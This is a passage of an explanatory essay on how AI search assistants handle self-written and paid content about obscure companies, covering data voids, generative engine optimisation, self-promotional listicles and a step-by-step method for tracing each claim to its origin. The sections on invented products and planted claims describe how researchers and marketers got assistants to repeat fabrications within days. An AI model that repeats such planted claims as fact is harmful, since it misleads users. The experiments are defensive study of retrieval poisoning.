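# How AI assistants should weigh what a subject has written about itself

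## Why some subjects write most of their own record

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about companies, products and organisations by combining what people have written about them. There is plenty to draw on for Toyota or the Red Cross, including news reports, court judgments, academic studies and thousands of customer reviews. There is far less for a company with forty employees, and most of it comes from the company or from people it pays. An assistant that summarises this text in a neutral voice presents advertising as fact, but refusing to believe any of it is unfair to honest firms that nobody else has had reason to write about.

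Suppose a user asks whether Tarnwell, an invented company, is sound and whether its test kits for well water work. The search results are typical. The company's website comes first, followed by an online shop that sells the kit using Tarnwell's description. A press release announces that the kit detects lead with 99% accuracy, and four news sites reprint it word for word. Tarnwell's office manager filled in the company's entry in a business directory. An investment site that charges companies for interviews has one with the chief executive, and another site has an analyst's report that Tarnwell commissioned. Tarnwell wrote, supplied or paid for the content of all ten pages, which are on ten different websites. Only the eleventh result, a forum post by a homeowner who found the colour strip hard to read, comes from somebody else. An assistant could easily turn these results into a confident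 paragraph with six links, and the user would have no way of knowing that all six rely on the same source.

### Who stands behind a page

The *subject* is the company, product, organisation or person that the user asks about, here Tarnwell and its kit. *Self-written text* is text that the subject wrote, or that others wrote at its direction or expense, so the analyst's report counts even though an outsider wrote it. An *interested source* is one that gains or loses depending on what the reader believes, such as a promoter who holds Tarnwell shares. Some interested sources gain when readers think badly of the subject, such as a rival maker of test kits or a short seller, who profits when the share price falls. Wikipedia's page on independent sources, which guides its volunteer editors, lists a competitor's website in the same column as the company's own press release.

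An *independent source* has no stake in the subject and did its own reporting, testing or analysis. A consumer magazine that bought the kit and compared its readings with a laboratory's would qualify. The four news sites may have no stake in Tarnwell, but they are not independent sources for the 99% figure because they did no work on it. Tarnwell is the figure's *origin*, the party that first made the claim, however many pages repeat it.

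Contact with the company does not by itself disqualify a source. Wikipedia editors have pointed out that reporters routinely talk to the firms they cover, and that an outlet which checks a press release and then writes its own story has done real reporting.

### Why outsiders write so little

Tarnwell has good reason to write about itself. Customers, investors and job applicants look it up, and a new page costs little and may bring in a sale. It also chose its own name. New brands tend to look for a web address and a search term that nobody else is using, as the technology researcher danah boyd recalled in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*. At first, the company is the only author of the pages that a search for such a name returns.

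Outsiders have much less to gain. A reporter who spends a week on Tarnwell ends up with a story for a few hundred readers. Stock analysts limit their time for the same reason, and product reviewers prefer things that many people will buy. Of the millions of companies and organisations in the world, very few are notable enough for an encyclopedia article, according to Wikipedia's article wizard, a guide for people who want to start one. The usual test is significant coverage in reliable sources independent of the subject.

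Copying then multiplies the little text there is. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, searched Bing and Google for Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of roughly 500 people. Both engines reported tens of thousands of results, but the first pages of results consisted mostly of pages that services such as AccuWeather, City-Data and Yellow Pages generate automatically for every town in the country. The town's residents didn't have to do anything to produce them. A company that supplies text to directories, shops and press-release services gets the same effect, and the copies carry its own wording.

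Listed companies with a low total share value, known as small caps, are a common example of subjects that write most of their own record. The smallest are called microcaps. Many file regular reports with a regulator, but they write those reports themselves. *Microcap Fraud*, from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warns that public information about microcaps is often scarce, which makes it easier for fraudsters to spread false information. It also warns that paid promotions in newsletters, investment research websites and newspapers can look like independent opinion.

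The manufacturer of a niche product writes its description, shops copy it, and there may be only a dozen reviews. At the extreme, the seller makes up a product name that did not exist before. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary supplement called Ulvexa. A parent asks an assistant whether Ulvexa is safe for a child, and the few pages the assistant finds all come from someone who wants parents to buy it.

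The only online information about little-known organisations, such as small charities, trade associations and private clinics, is often their own "About" page and announcements. An About page can be as sober in tone as an encyclopedia entry, so tone is a poor guide to who wrote it.

### Two routes into an assistant

Text about a subject reaches an assistant either in training or at the moment of the question.

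Language models learn to predict text, most of it from the web. Developers usually start from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) by type of page, using a small classifier they had trained on a larger model's labels. In their labelling instructions, they caution that an organisation's About page may resemble a knowledge article but is unverified and may contain self-promotion. They also worked out how the mix of page types changes under two popular quality filters. FineWeb-Edu favours pages of educational value, and DCLM favours pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

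| Type of page | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisations' own news | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Organisations' About pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Journalists' news articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |

The top three rows, which are mostly self-written text, add up to 16.6% of the cleaned corpus, nearly twice the share of journalism. Filtering makes the two shares nearly equal, partly because it removes journalism too. Some advertising remains after filtering. In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) rated documents for commercial bias on a five-step scale and examined 10,000 from each quality tier of Nemotron-CC, another training corpus. Even the tier labelled "high" contained heavily promotional documents and pure marketing.

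These corpora are open to inspection, but the precise training data behind ChatGPT and Claude is undisclosed, according to *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025), so the shares in commercial products may differ. The percentages also describe the web as a whole. The self-written share is presumably much higher for an obscure subject, since journalists write mainly about well-known ones. Common Crawl also leaves out pages that require a login, including a lot of social media, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). The archive would therefore miss a complaint about Tarnwell in a closed homeowners' group but could include Tarnwell's product page, which is open to any crawler.

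The other route is *retrieval*, in which an assistant queries a search engine, reads some of the results and answers from them, usually with links. Retrieval matters most for obscure subjects, because the model has learned so little about them in training. When someone asks about Tarnwell, the assistant's evidence is whichever pages rank well in a search for that name.

### Data voids

Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term *data void* in 2018. He and danah boyd defined it as a search term for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic". With little good material to rank higher, a search engine is more likely to return poor material.

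Golebiewski and boyd worried mainly about political manipulation. Almost nobody searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. People on Twitter and Reddit then tried to link the gunman to the left-wing Antifa movement, and within hours they had influenced the first page of search results. But the attack also brought reporters. VICE published a rebuttal, the fact-checking site Snopes wrote a report, and soon there was plenty to read about the town. No event sends reporters to Tarnwell, so an exaggerated claim on its website can stand for ten years without anybody contradicting it.

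In the fuller edition of *Data Voids*, Golebiewski and boyd propose that search engines and content creators anticipate the risky voids and fill them with good material. That is feasible for some contested political terms, but it seems unlikely to work for millions of small companies, where the void exists because nobody has a reason to write about them.

Assistants make a data void harder to notice because a fluent written answer leaves out most of the cues that a search results page gives. On a results page, the user can see that the links are an odd assortment with no reputable outlet among them. Google also puts warning banners on some results pages, although *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) documents voids that had no banner.

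Guerra and colleagues measured how often this happens. They made up claims on 56 topics that had little or no coverage on the web, published a single page on each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a cited source. The rate was 56% when the page was on a long-established website and zero when it was on a new site that nobody had submitted to a search engine. Only 26.8% of the 149 answers that used the page's content included any warning or hedge. When the question was asked in a neutral tone, 8 out of 50 did.

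The researchers planted fabrications, which most companies do not do, and the versions they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, do not represent every assistant. But the experiment understates the problem in one respect. Guerra and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound because several pages on several sites could make a claim appear corroborated, and an ordinary small company already has such pages without having planned it.

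### Interest, error and dishonesty

None of this means that Tarnwell is lying. Psychologists who study how people decide whom to trust separate a source's competence from its motives. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* that these psychologists divide motives into incentives (does the speaker stand to gain from deceiving the listener?) and intentions (does the speaker mean to help or to manipulate?). These questions can have quite different answers for the same sentence on a company's website.

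A source is interested when it has something to gain or lose. Tarnwell has an interest in nearly everything it publishes, including its correct postal address. A source is wrong when it asserts something false, even in good faith. Tarnwell's founder may sincerely believe the 99% figure because it came from a trial with clean laboratory water, when well water containing iron gives worse readings. The homeowner on the forum, who has no stake, may also be wrong. A source is dishonest when it intends to mislead, as a company does when it displays a certificate it never obtained. Tarnwell could also be dishonest without saying anything false, by printing five letters from delighted customers and not mentioning thirty refunds. True statements selected by someone who left others out are called *filtered evidence*.

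An assistant that confuses interest, dishonesty and falsehood will make errors in both directions. It may call a firm's figures dubious when all it knows is that the firm published them. Or it may accept the figures as established because it sees no sign of dishonesty, though honest founders are often mistaken about their own products. Disclosure of payment doesn't show that a claim is reliable either. The SEC cautions that fraudsters sometimes try to make a promotion look legitimate by disclosing that they were paid for it.

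Ignoring everything an obscure subject has written about itself would leave almost nothing to go on. The subject usually knows more about itself than anyone else does, and it is often the only source for what the kit costs, which metals it detects and where the office is. Even Wikipedia, which is strict about independence, lets editors cite what people publish about themselves. Its policy on biographies of living persons sets several conditions, among them that the material is not unduly self-serving and makes no claims about third parties. The policy concerns people, but the same conditions work fairly well for a company's statements. A statement that the kit costs £35 meets both conditions, while a claim that it is the most accurate on the market fails both, because it is self-serving and is also a claim about every competitor.

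Discarding what a company writes about itself would also be unfair. Thin coverage mostly reflects what editors think their readers want, and is very weak evidence of how a company behaves. An honest firm with forty employees can have much the same pages online as a fraudulent one. Wu and colleagues, summarising the psychological research, write that neither blind trust nor complete dismissal serves the listener when reliable and deceptive sources are mixed.

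So the assistant has to use the text carefully. It has to trace each claim to its origin and find out who wrote and paid for the pages that repeat it. It then has to weigh the claim, which for Tarnwell means relying on the stated price and trusting the 99% figure much less. The answer itself has to tell the user who wrote and paid for the evidence. The assistant's developers have to test whether it does these things, and the test has to include honest small companies, because an assistant that distrusted everyone would get a perfect score on a test made up only of frauds.

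## How much promotional text reaches assistants' answers

Kumar (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, sorted 149,912 links that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity gave in their answers between March and May 2026. The questions were about the markets of 102 brands. The website of the brand in question received 2.9% of the links, and other companies' commercial pages received 75.2%. YouTube and other video received 4.2%, technology and business media 3.8%, and Reddit and other forums 3.3%. Kumar co-founded Ranqo, which collected the data and tracks how often assistants mention its customers.

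So the description of a subject often comes from its rivals. Suppose somebody asks for a good lead test for well water without naming Tarnwell. The assistant may find a blog post in which another manufacturer ranks its own kit first and Tarnwell's fifth, with two sentences about Tarnwell whose content the rival chose. But Kumar counted pages by who owned them, not by whom they described, and many are homepages and product pages on which a company writes about itself. The share of links that lead to a rival's account of the brand must therefore be well below 75.2%.

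The 2.9% figure also understates how often assistants use self-written text. Only about 9% of the questions in Ranqo's first runs named a brand. An answer to "best running shoes" may link to the websites of half a dozen manufacturers, and every link except the tracked brand's counts as another company's page. Together, companies' own sites received about 78% of the links. Kumar gives no separate breakdown for questions that name a brand, where the subject's own pages presumably have a larger share.

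### Why an earlier study found the opposite

In September 2025, Chen and Chen reported in *Generative Engine Optimization* that AI search strongly favors third-party media. They put 1,000 ranking questions, such as "Rank the best smartphones from 1 to 10", to Google and to a version of GPT-4o that searches the web, and sorted the linked sites into brand, social and earned media. *Earned media* is a marketing term for coverage that a company neither wrote nor bought, and they applied it to independent media, review sites and comparison sites. In the United States, earned media received 92.1% of GPT-4o's links on consumer electronics, 81.9% on cars and 72.7% on software. In Google's ordinary results, the share was about 45% for both cars and software.

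Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. Plenty of magazines and websites test smartphones and cars, so an assistant has reviews to choose from. Ranqo's customers are mostly software firms, financial technology companies and Indian consumer brands, which get fewer such reviews. Chen and Chen's results weakly support this explanation, since brands' sites made up 18.1% of GPT-4o's links on cars and 26.7% on software. The brands' share also rose when the user was ready to buy, as in "Buy iPhone 15 online".

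The labels differ too. Chen and Chen had a language model label each website as a whole, and their "earned" label covers much more than independent sources. It includes comparison sites, which often take commission on the products they rank, and would include all four news sites that reprinted Tarnwell's press release. Kumar's categories instead overcount promotional text, because a fair-minded article on a software company's blog counts as a corporate page.

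The amount of promotional text also depends on the assistant. When Chen and Chen compared assistants on consumer electronics, brand and retailer sites made up 31.6% of Perplexity's links and very few of ChatGPT's or Claude's. A year later, *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026), by two researchers who had worked on the earlier study, found the order reversed. From 24 June to 21 September 2026, the two asked 651 questions a day about home internet in the United States. Internet providers' own websites received 64.3% of ChatGPT's links, 16.8% of Gemini's and 6.8% of Perplexity's, though Perplexity gave no links in 96% of its answers. Many of the questions were about prices, equipment and customer support, for which the provider is the obvious source. The researchers also used small, cheap models through the developers' programming interfaces, which may behave differently from the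 consumer apps.

Their second set of questions is closer to Tarnwell's situation. It was about proposal-writing software for architects, engineers and builders, a market of small vendors that few people have heard of. About half of each assistant's links went to the vendors' websites.

| Study | Questions | Assistant | Links to companies' own sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Chen | Rankings of cars, US | GPT-4o with search | 18.1% |
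| Chen and Chen | Rankings of software, US | GPT-4o with search | 26.7% |
| Kumar | Markets of 102 brands | Five assistants | about 78% |
| Chen and Koudas | US home internet | ChatGPT | 64.3% |
| Chen and Koudas | US home internet | Gemini | 16.8% |
| Chen and Koudas | Niche business software | Three assistants | about half |

No single percentage applies to all AI search. The last row is probably the best guide for a small vendor, although it is based on 55 questions from one part of the software industry.

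Independent publishers are also withdrawing from some of these products. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries through Google's ordinary search, Gemini and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. The first source came from one of the thousand most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Both AI products were also less likely than ordinary search to use government and educational sites. Gemini never cited 21 large publishers, among them Reuters, the BBC and Consumer Reports, and all 21 block the crawler that Google uses for its AI models. Grossman and colleagues did not count promotional pages, but companies with something to sell have good reason to allow the crawler, so blocking by publishers probably raises the promotional share of the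 pages still available to these products.

### Lists in which the publisher comes first

Promotion most often takes the form of a list. A *self-promotional listicle* is a "best of" article whose publisher includes its own product, usually in first place. Lily Ray, a search consultant, found 184 such pages from 146 software brands in her own data. She estimated their launch dates from the month in which each first drew visitors, and the number launched rose sharply in 2025. Her article *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors* reports that Shopify published more than a hundred articles naming its own e-commerce platform as the best for one purpose or another, and has since been removing many of them. By 2026, The Atlantic had covered the practice in Will Oremus's article "Your Search Results Are Getting Sloptimized".

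These lists are a form of *generative engine optimisation* (GEO), the trade of trying to get assistants to mention, cite and recommend a client, much as search engine optimisation (SEO) tries to get the client's pages to the top of Google. According to Kumar, the researchers who coined the term reported that adding quotations, statistics and citations to a page made it 25% to 40% more visible in answers, but on a later benchmark most such tactics did nothing and some backfired. Agencies also recommend blocks of frequently asked questions. Chen and Koudas found that pages with these blocks received 18.1% more citations than other pages, but the advantage vanished when they compared pages of the same website, because the blocks are more common on sites that assistants cite anyway. A title or paragraph that closely matched the user's question did help. This largely explains the use of listicles,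 whose titles nearly match the question a shopper types. Ray adds that few companies competed for such phrases until recently, because most were embarrassed to publish anything so biased.

Lists of all kinds, including honest ones, made up 21% of the links in Kumar's data, more than any other format. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software, also found that "best X" lists were the most prominent type of page among ChatGPT's sources. The *Self-Promotional Content Data Study*, by Minuttia and Convex Works, gives the best estimate of how many are self-promotional. The two firms put 18,084 questions about software to Google Search, AI Overviews, ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, then labelled each cited page by type and author. Between 34% and 47% of the cited lists were self-promotional. Of these, 87% ranked the publisher's own product first, and only 16% clearly disclosed that the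 publisher sold one of the listed products. The self-promotional share ranged from 12% in some categories of software to 76% in others. The citations were spread across many vendors, with the twenty most cited receiving only 6%.

*Self-promotional listicles analysis* (Wells, 2026) gives a much lower figure, attributing about 11% of citations to self-promotional listicles. Wells, who works for the AI-visibility company Peec, tracked 232,000 citations on six platforms from December 2025 to February 2026. Minuttia and Convex Works divided by the number of cited listicles, whereas Wells writes of a share of all citations. On that reading, if lists are 21% of all links, as in Kumar's data, and 34% to 47% of them are self-promotional, then self-promotional lists receive 7% to 10% of all links, which is close to Wells's figure.

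However, Wells's description of the method suggests a different denominator. Each week Wells took the thousand listicles that the platforms retrieved most often, so the 232,000 may all be citations of listicles. In that case the two studies disagree by a factor of three or four. The questions could explain some of the gap, because nearly all of Minuttia's asked for alternatives to a product or compared two products, and vendors write a lot of pages for those searches. Wells also identified self-promotional lists by matching the website's name to a product on the list, which misses any vendor whose product and website have different names.

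All these counts of listicles come from firms that sell marketing or AI-visibility services, which benefit when companies worry about what assistants say. Kumar acknowledges the conflict of interest and hasn't released the underlying database. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and some of the findings don't help these firms sell their services. Wells advises clients against self-promotional lists, and Kumar concedes having no evidence that Ranqo's recommendations work. The university studies by Chen and Koudas and by Grossman and colleagues are a useful check on which sites get cited, but they don't count self-promotional lists.

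### Invented products and titles

Several people have published false claims to see whether assistants would repeat them. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain gave himself an invented title as a hot-dog eater. In a passage that a reader quoted beneath *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026), Germain boasted that he had made ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search tell users he was "really, really good at eating hot dogs". According to the BBC article's headline, this took 20 minutes.

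Other tests involved products. The Star reported in *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) that a Chinese chatbot had recommended the Apollo 9, a nonexistent smart wristband with "quantum-entanglement sensors" and "black hole-level battery life". Somebody had deliberately put the nonsensical marketing copy online. In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) invented a luxury paperweight company and spread three made-up stories about it. Almost every assistant tested used the stories, and they tended to favor the most detailed one.

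These are anecdotes, and failed stunts don't usually get written up. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) were more systematic in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They recorded which websites ten assistants cite most, then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms connected with those sites. New users faced only low or medium barriers on 15 of the 22. The researchers then made up a concept that appeared nowhere on the web and posted about it on the platforms the assistants favoured. Within seven days, eight of the ten assistants had cited the posts.

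The choice of website mattered more than the amount of text. In five matched pairs of topics, a single article on a favoured platform appeared in answers sooner than articles elsewhere. The best result on a less favoured platform took 20 posts, and the researchers' own WordPress site got no citations within a week even after 40. Guerra and colleagues' pages on new, unsubmitted websites did no better. A small company's new website may therefore have less influence than what the company posts on a large public platform, where users can't tell from the familiar address who wrote the text.

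Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO vendor $14, and it placed 13 posts about a fabricated research topic on five platforms in 28 minutes. Within the hour, one assistant cited a post and repeated marker phrases that the researchers had hidden in the text. They made only one such purchase and make no claim about how often these campaigns succeed. Planting a claim is harder when assistants can find other material on the topic. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, points out that the researchers' other topics mostly failed to reach assistants' answers. A concept that exists nowhere else is the easiest to plant, and Tarnwell's 99% figure is close to that case because nobody else has published a figure for the same kit.

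### Cited but not recommended

An assistant may cite a company's self-promotional list but recommend its competitors. Ray collected Google's AI Overviews for 100 queries of the form "best help desk software" on three dates between April and June 2026, and 80 of the queries produced an overview. Google cited self-promotional listicles 323 times, and in 224 of those cases (69%) it didn't recommend the publisher. For instance, it cited a list in which Pylon ranked itself first for help-desk software, but recommended Zendesk, Freshdesk and Help Scout from that list instead.

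Ray believes that Google has started to discount self-praise. That may be right, but an assistant that favoured the names it saw most often would produce much the same result, even if it ignored who wrote each list. Pylon is probably the only publisher that ranks Pylon first, whereas Zendesk is on nearly every publisher's list, so such an assistant would recommend Zendesk and leave Pylon out. Ray's figure also pools the three dates and has no baseline from before the supposed change, so it can't show that Google behaves differently now.

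If counting is the explanation, self-promotion should work better when there are few lists to count. An experiment at Ahrefs suggests that it does. For *Self-Promotional Content Works—Until It Backfires*, Makosiewicz (2026) published 34 promotional pages on five websites and examined 9,886 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot between February and May 2026. Some of the pages promoted a well-known Ahrefs product, and others promoted a new conference, Ahrefs Evolve.

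Before the promotional pages went up, Makosiewicz recorded every combination of assistant and question in which the brand never appeared. The Evolve conference later appeared in 72 of these combinations, and 82% of the new mentions were in answers that cited one of the promotional pages. For the established product the figure was 6%, because assistants already had many pages about it by other people. Copilot went from almost never naming Evolve to naming it in 65% of its answers in May, while Perplexity barely changed. But 43% of the answers that cited a conference page never mentioned Evolve and recommended other events, many of them from the same page. For the established product, only 11% of such answers left the brand out.

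The baseline lasted only six days, and citations vary from day to day (a typical page appeared on about one eligible day in three), so a few of the 72 gaps might have filled anyway. Ahrefs also has a far stronger website than most small firms. But the difference between 82% and 6% is large, and Chen and Koudas found something similar without planting anything. In their niche software market, the odds that ChatGPT named a vendor were about 40 times higher when it cited a third-party page naming that vendor. In the home internet market, where the model had already learned about the big providers in training, the odds were about four times higher. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a page or two can determine whether an assistant mentions an obscure company.

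When an assistant recommends one company but cites a competitor's page, the citation can look to the user like a third party's endorsement. For example, a link to Pylon's blog might appear beneath a recommendation of Help Scout, but Pylon is a competitor that put Help Scout on its list to make the list look complete or to attract people searching for Help Scout.

### Whether the products are correcting for it

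Google seems to have acted against these lists in its ordinary search results. Around 20 January 2026, visits from search began to fall sharply at dozens of companies that had published them in bulk. Most of the more than 40 sites Ray analysed had also been mass-producing AI-written articles, so the lists may not have been the main reason for the fall, and Ray is inferring Google's intention from traffic figures. Some AI answers now include warnings. When Ray asked about the best SEO experts, an AI Overview included a warning that the industry was "saturated with self-proclaimed experts", and Claude gave a similar one.

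Wells found no correction in the assistants' citations. Over the twelve weeks to February 2026, self-promotional lists made up a steady 10% to 12% of Perplexity's citations and 3% to 5% of ChatGPT's. In Google's AI Mode, a chat version of its search, the share dipped to 9% or 10% in February, which fits Ray's January date but is also within normal weekly variation. Ray's later data are consistent with this, since Google was still citing the lists in June even when it recommended other products.

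ChatGPT's low rate may understate the influence of promotional text because it counts only the pages the assistant linked to, not those it read without citing. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT consulted 26 pages for a typical question and cited three. It was much less likely to cite a roundup than another page at the same position in its search results, but the uncited roundups may still have influenced the answer. In the Ahrefs experiment, assistants often retrieved a conference page without linking to it, and 74% of those answers promoted only other people's conferences.

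Other changes seem to have little to do with who wrote the page. Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports that older lists lost citations in early 2026, while pages that mentioned the year 2026 gained them. For example, ChatGPT's citations of a list of remote desktop software on G2, a user review site, fell by 73% in January. A preference for recent pages can favor a vendor who changes the date every January over a careful reviewer.

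According to Seer Interactive's *The Proof*, ChatGPT 5.5 has also replaced generic searches such as "top GEO agencies" with searches for particular firms and people. The agency interprets this as an attempt to keep out low-quality lists. It may well do that, but it can also lead ChatGPT straight to the companies' own pages. In the study by Minuttia and Convex Works, 92% of the searches that ChatGPT restricted to a single website targeted a vendor's own site. The method does little for obscure firms, because ChatGPT can't search for a name it hasn't encountered. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT added a brand the user hadn't mentioned to 28% of its searches about home internet, but to only 3% in the niche software market.

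Assistants do sometimes tell the user that a claim comes from an interested source. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test the broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. When researchers asked how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the numbers "appear to originate from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts". State media are well known, however, and plenty has been written about whom they serve. Few vendors' lists make clear who published them and what the publisher sells, so an assistant would usually have to work that out for itself before it could give a similar warning.

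## How to find out who wrote and paid for each source

The clues to who wrote and paid for a page tend to be in the parts that an assistant skips when looking for an answer, such as the byline, the date and the small print. For example, a user is thinking of buying shares in Halden Ridge Metals, an invented company that extracts nickel from the waste heaps of old mines. The user asks whether the process works at commercial scale, and the assistant collects twenty pages.

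| Number | Pages | Claim about the process |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Three pages of the company's website, two press releases and a site with the name Nickel Explained | Recovers 91% of the nickel at commercial scale |
| 7 | Articles on finance and mining news sites | The same |
| 3 | Articles in an investment newsletter | The same, and the shares are cheap |
| 2 | Interviews with the chief executive | "We are commercial today" |
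| 1 | The company's annual filing with the regulator | Recovered 91% in a 30-day run at a demonstration plant that treats 20 tonnes a day |
| 1 | A report in the local newspaper | The plant took one lorry-load of waste on each of three days |

Eighteen of the twenty pages support the claim that the process works at commercial scale, and two dispute it. But the pages have only two origins, the company and the newspaper, which an assistant can establish in six steps.

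### Step 1: who publishes the page

The assistant first identifies the publisher and its owner. It looks at the About page, the legal notice, the copyright line and the privacy policy, which often gives a postal address even when the rest of a site is anonymous. Company registers may show who owns the publisher. The assistant uses these to decide whether the publisher is the subject, has a stake in the subject, or has no visible connection to it.

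Five of Halden Ridge's six pages are easy to recognise as its own. The sixth, Nickel Explained, looks like an educational site, but its privacy policy gives Halden Ridge's address, so it belongs with the other five.

The organization that hosts a document may not have written it. Halden Ridge's annual filing is on the regulator's website, but the company wrote all of it. Wikipedia's page on independent sources treats the American equivalent, Form 10-K, as non-independent for this reason, even though a company officer who lies on the form can go to prison. The threat of prison is a good reason to trust such a filing more than a press release, but the filing is still not independent of the company.

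According to the same page, a newspaper may not be independent when it covers its owner's businesses or local firms whose advertising it depends on. Halden Ridge is a large employer in a small valley, so the assistant should check whether the company owns or sponsors the local paper. In this example, the company does neither.

### Step 2: who paid

Next the assistant checks the page and its web address for labels such as "sponsored", "partner content" or "paid post", and looks for disclaimers at the foot of the page. It also reads the publisher's advertising page, where some outlets openly sell articles and interviews. If the subject paid for the text, the assistant treats it as written by the subject, even if the byline names someone else.

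One of the three newsletter articles ends with a notice that Halden Ridge paid $30,000 for three months of coverage. US law requires paid promoters of a stock to disclose the payment. The other two articles have no notice, but the newsletter published them within the same three months. The assistant should therefore attribute all three to the company. If it checked each article separately, it would mistake the other two for independent opinion.

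An affiliate notice means that the publisher earns a commission when a reader clicks through and buys something. The publisher therefore has a reason to recommend buying and to leave out products that pay no commission. The maker of any one product may still have had no say in the text, so the assistant should record that the publisher has a financial interest but not call the review self-written.

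Software that converts web pages into plain text for a model often strips out menus, sidebars and footers, and can remove the disclaimer with them. A developer who wants an assistant to carry out this step has to make sure the disclaimer reaches the model.

### Step 3: whether the outlet did its own work

*What's in the News?* (2025) points out that news articles typically contain no citations, although much of their information comes from earlier articles, news agencies and press releases. The assistant therefore has to look for signs of original reporting: a named staff writer, a visit, a document the company did not supply, or a person the company did not put forward.

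A Wikipedia user essay on churnalism, the practice of turning press releases into news with little or no checking, recommends searching for an article's title to see where else it appears. A genuine news story usually appears on the publisher's site and a few affiliates. A press release appears on distribution services such as PR Newswire and Business Wire and on dozens of sites that take their feeds.

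The essay's main example closely resembles Halden Ridge. In 2016 Thunder Energies, a company whose shares traded over the counter, announced that its new telescope had detected "Invisible Terrestrial Entities". CNN Money and Yahoo Finance both carried the press release almost unchanged. A trade publication, News of Science, ran it under the byline "By a News Reporter-Staff News Editor at News of Science", so a byline is little help unless it names somebody. The company's stock ticker symbol in the first sentence was another clue, since that is normal in a press release but odd in a report of a scientific discovery.

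An assistant can test whether an article is independent of its subject by removing everything the subject supplied and seeing what is left. This is more useful than looking for quotations from the company, since even The Wall Street Journal's exposé of Theranos, the blood-testing company, quoted it repeatedly. Nothing is left of any of the seven Halden Ridge articles on finance and mining sites. The local newspaper's report also repeats the 91% figure and quotes the chief executive, but without them it still has the reporter's own count of lorries, made at the gate on three days.

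Most interviews fail the test. According to Wikipedia's essay on interviews, even a highly respected publication does not present an interviewee's answers as having been checked, so editors should treat them like self-published text. The answers are good evidence only that the chief executive made the claim. When an interviewer brings their own evidence and challenges the answers, as investigative programmes do, the interviewer's material counts separately. Neither of Halden Ridge's interviewers did this. The introduction to an interview deserves the same suspicion as the answers, because publications often ask the interviewee for a short biography and print it unchanged.

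### Wikipedia's two tests of independence

Wikipedia's volunteers have argued over these questions for years, and their guideline on companies and organisations is the closest thing to a tested set of rules. They adopted a major revision of it on 22 March 2018, after what the editor Jytdog (2018) described as a flood of promotional pages. According to the new introduction, the stricter rules on sources are there "to prevent gaming of the rules by marketing and public relations professionals". Editors first tried and failed to agree on criteria based on the organisation itself, such as its budget or number of employees, and then turned to the quality of the sources. Judging sources is also fairer for an assistant to do, since it doesn't penalise a company for being small.

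The guideline requires a source to have both functional and intellectual independence. *Functional independence* means the author has no relationship with the company, which rules out staff, owners, investors, suppliers, distributors, customers and competitors. *Intellectual independence* means the content includes original analysis, investigation or fact-checking by somebody unconnected with the company.

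One test of independence isn't enough, and only the local newspaper passes both. The finance sites that posted the seven reposts have no relationship with Halden Ridge, so they are functionally independent, but they are not intellectually independent because they added nothing to the release. An engineer whom Halden Ridge hired to do original testing would be intellectually independent but not functionally independent.

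Wikipedia's editors do not always apply the second test. Their page on independent sources counts a newspaper article as independent of a company even if it only quotes the chief executive on last quarter's revenue, because the newspaper decided whether to report the figure and whom to trust. That is a reasonable way to judge whether the company has attracted attention, but the article adds very little evidence that the figure is right, because the reporter probably had no way to check it.

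Both tests are too strict for an assistant in some respects, because they were designed to decide whether a company should have an encyclopedia article. Editors who lack good sources can delete the article, but an assistant still has a user waiting for an answer. Excluding customers would remove the only outsider who had used Tarnwell's kit, a homeowner who found its colour strip hard to read. Excluding competitors would remove a rival's laboratory comparison, which might be biased and still correct. A company's filing fails both tests but may be the best available evidence of its plant's size.

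Jytdog's article explains that Wikipedia sets a higher standard for sources that establish a company's notability than for sources that support a fact within an article. An editor may use the company's own material to support a fact if the text makes the connection clear, as in "Organization X said 10,000 people showed up". An assistant can likewise apply the strict tests when it counts origins, then keep the sources that failed, with a note of who wrote or paid for each.

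### Step 4: which pages share an origin

Most of the twenty pages contain no original work, so the assistant compares their wording, figures, quotations and dates to find out where the content came from.

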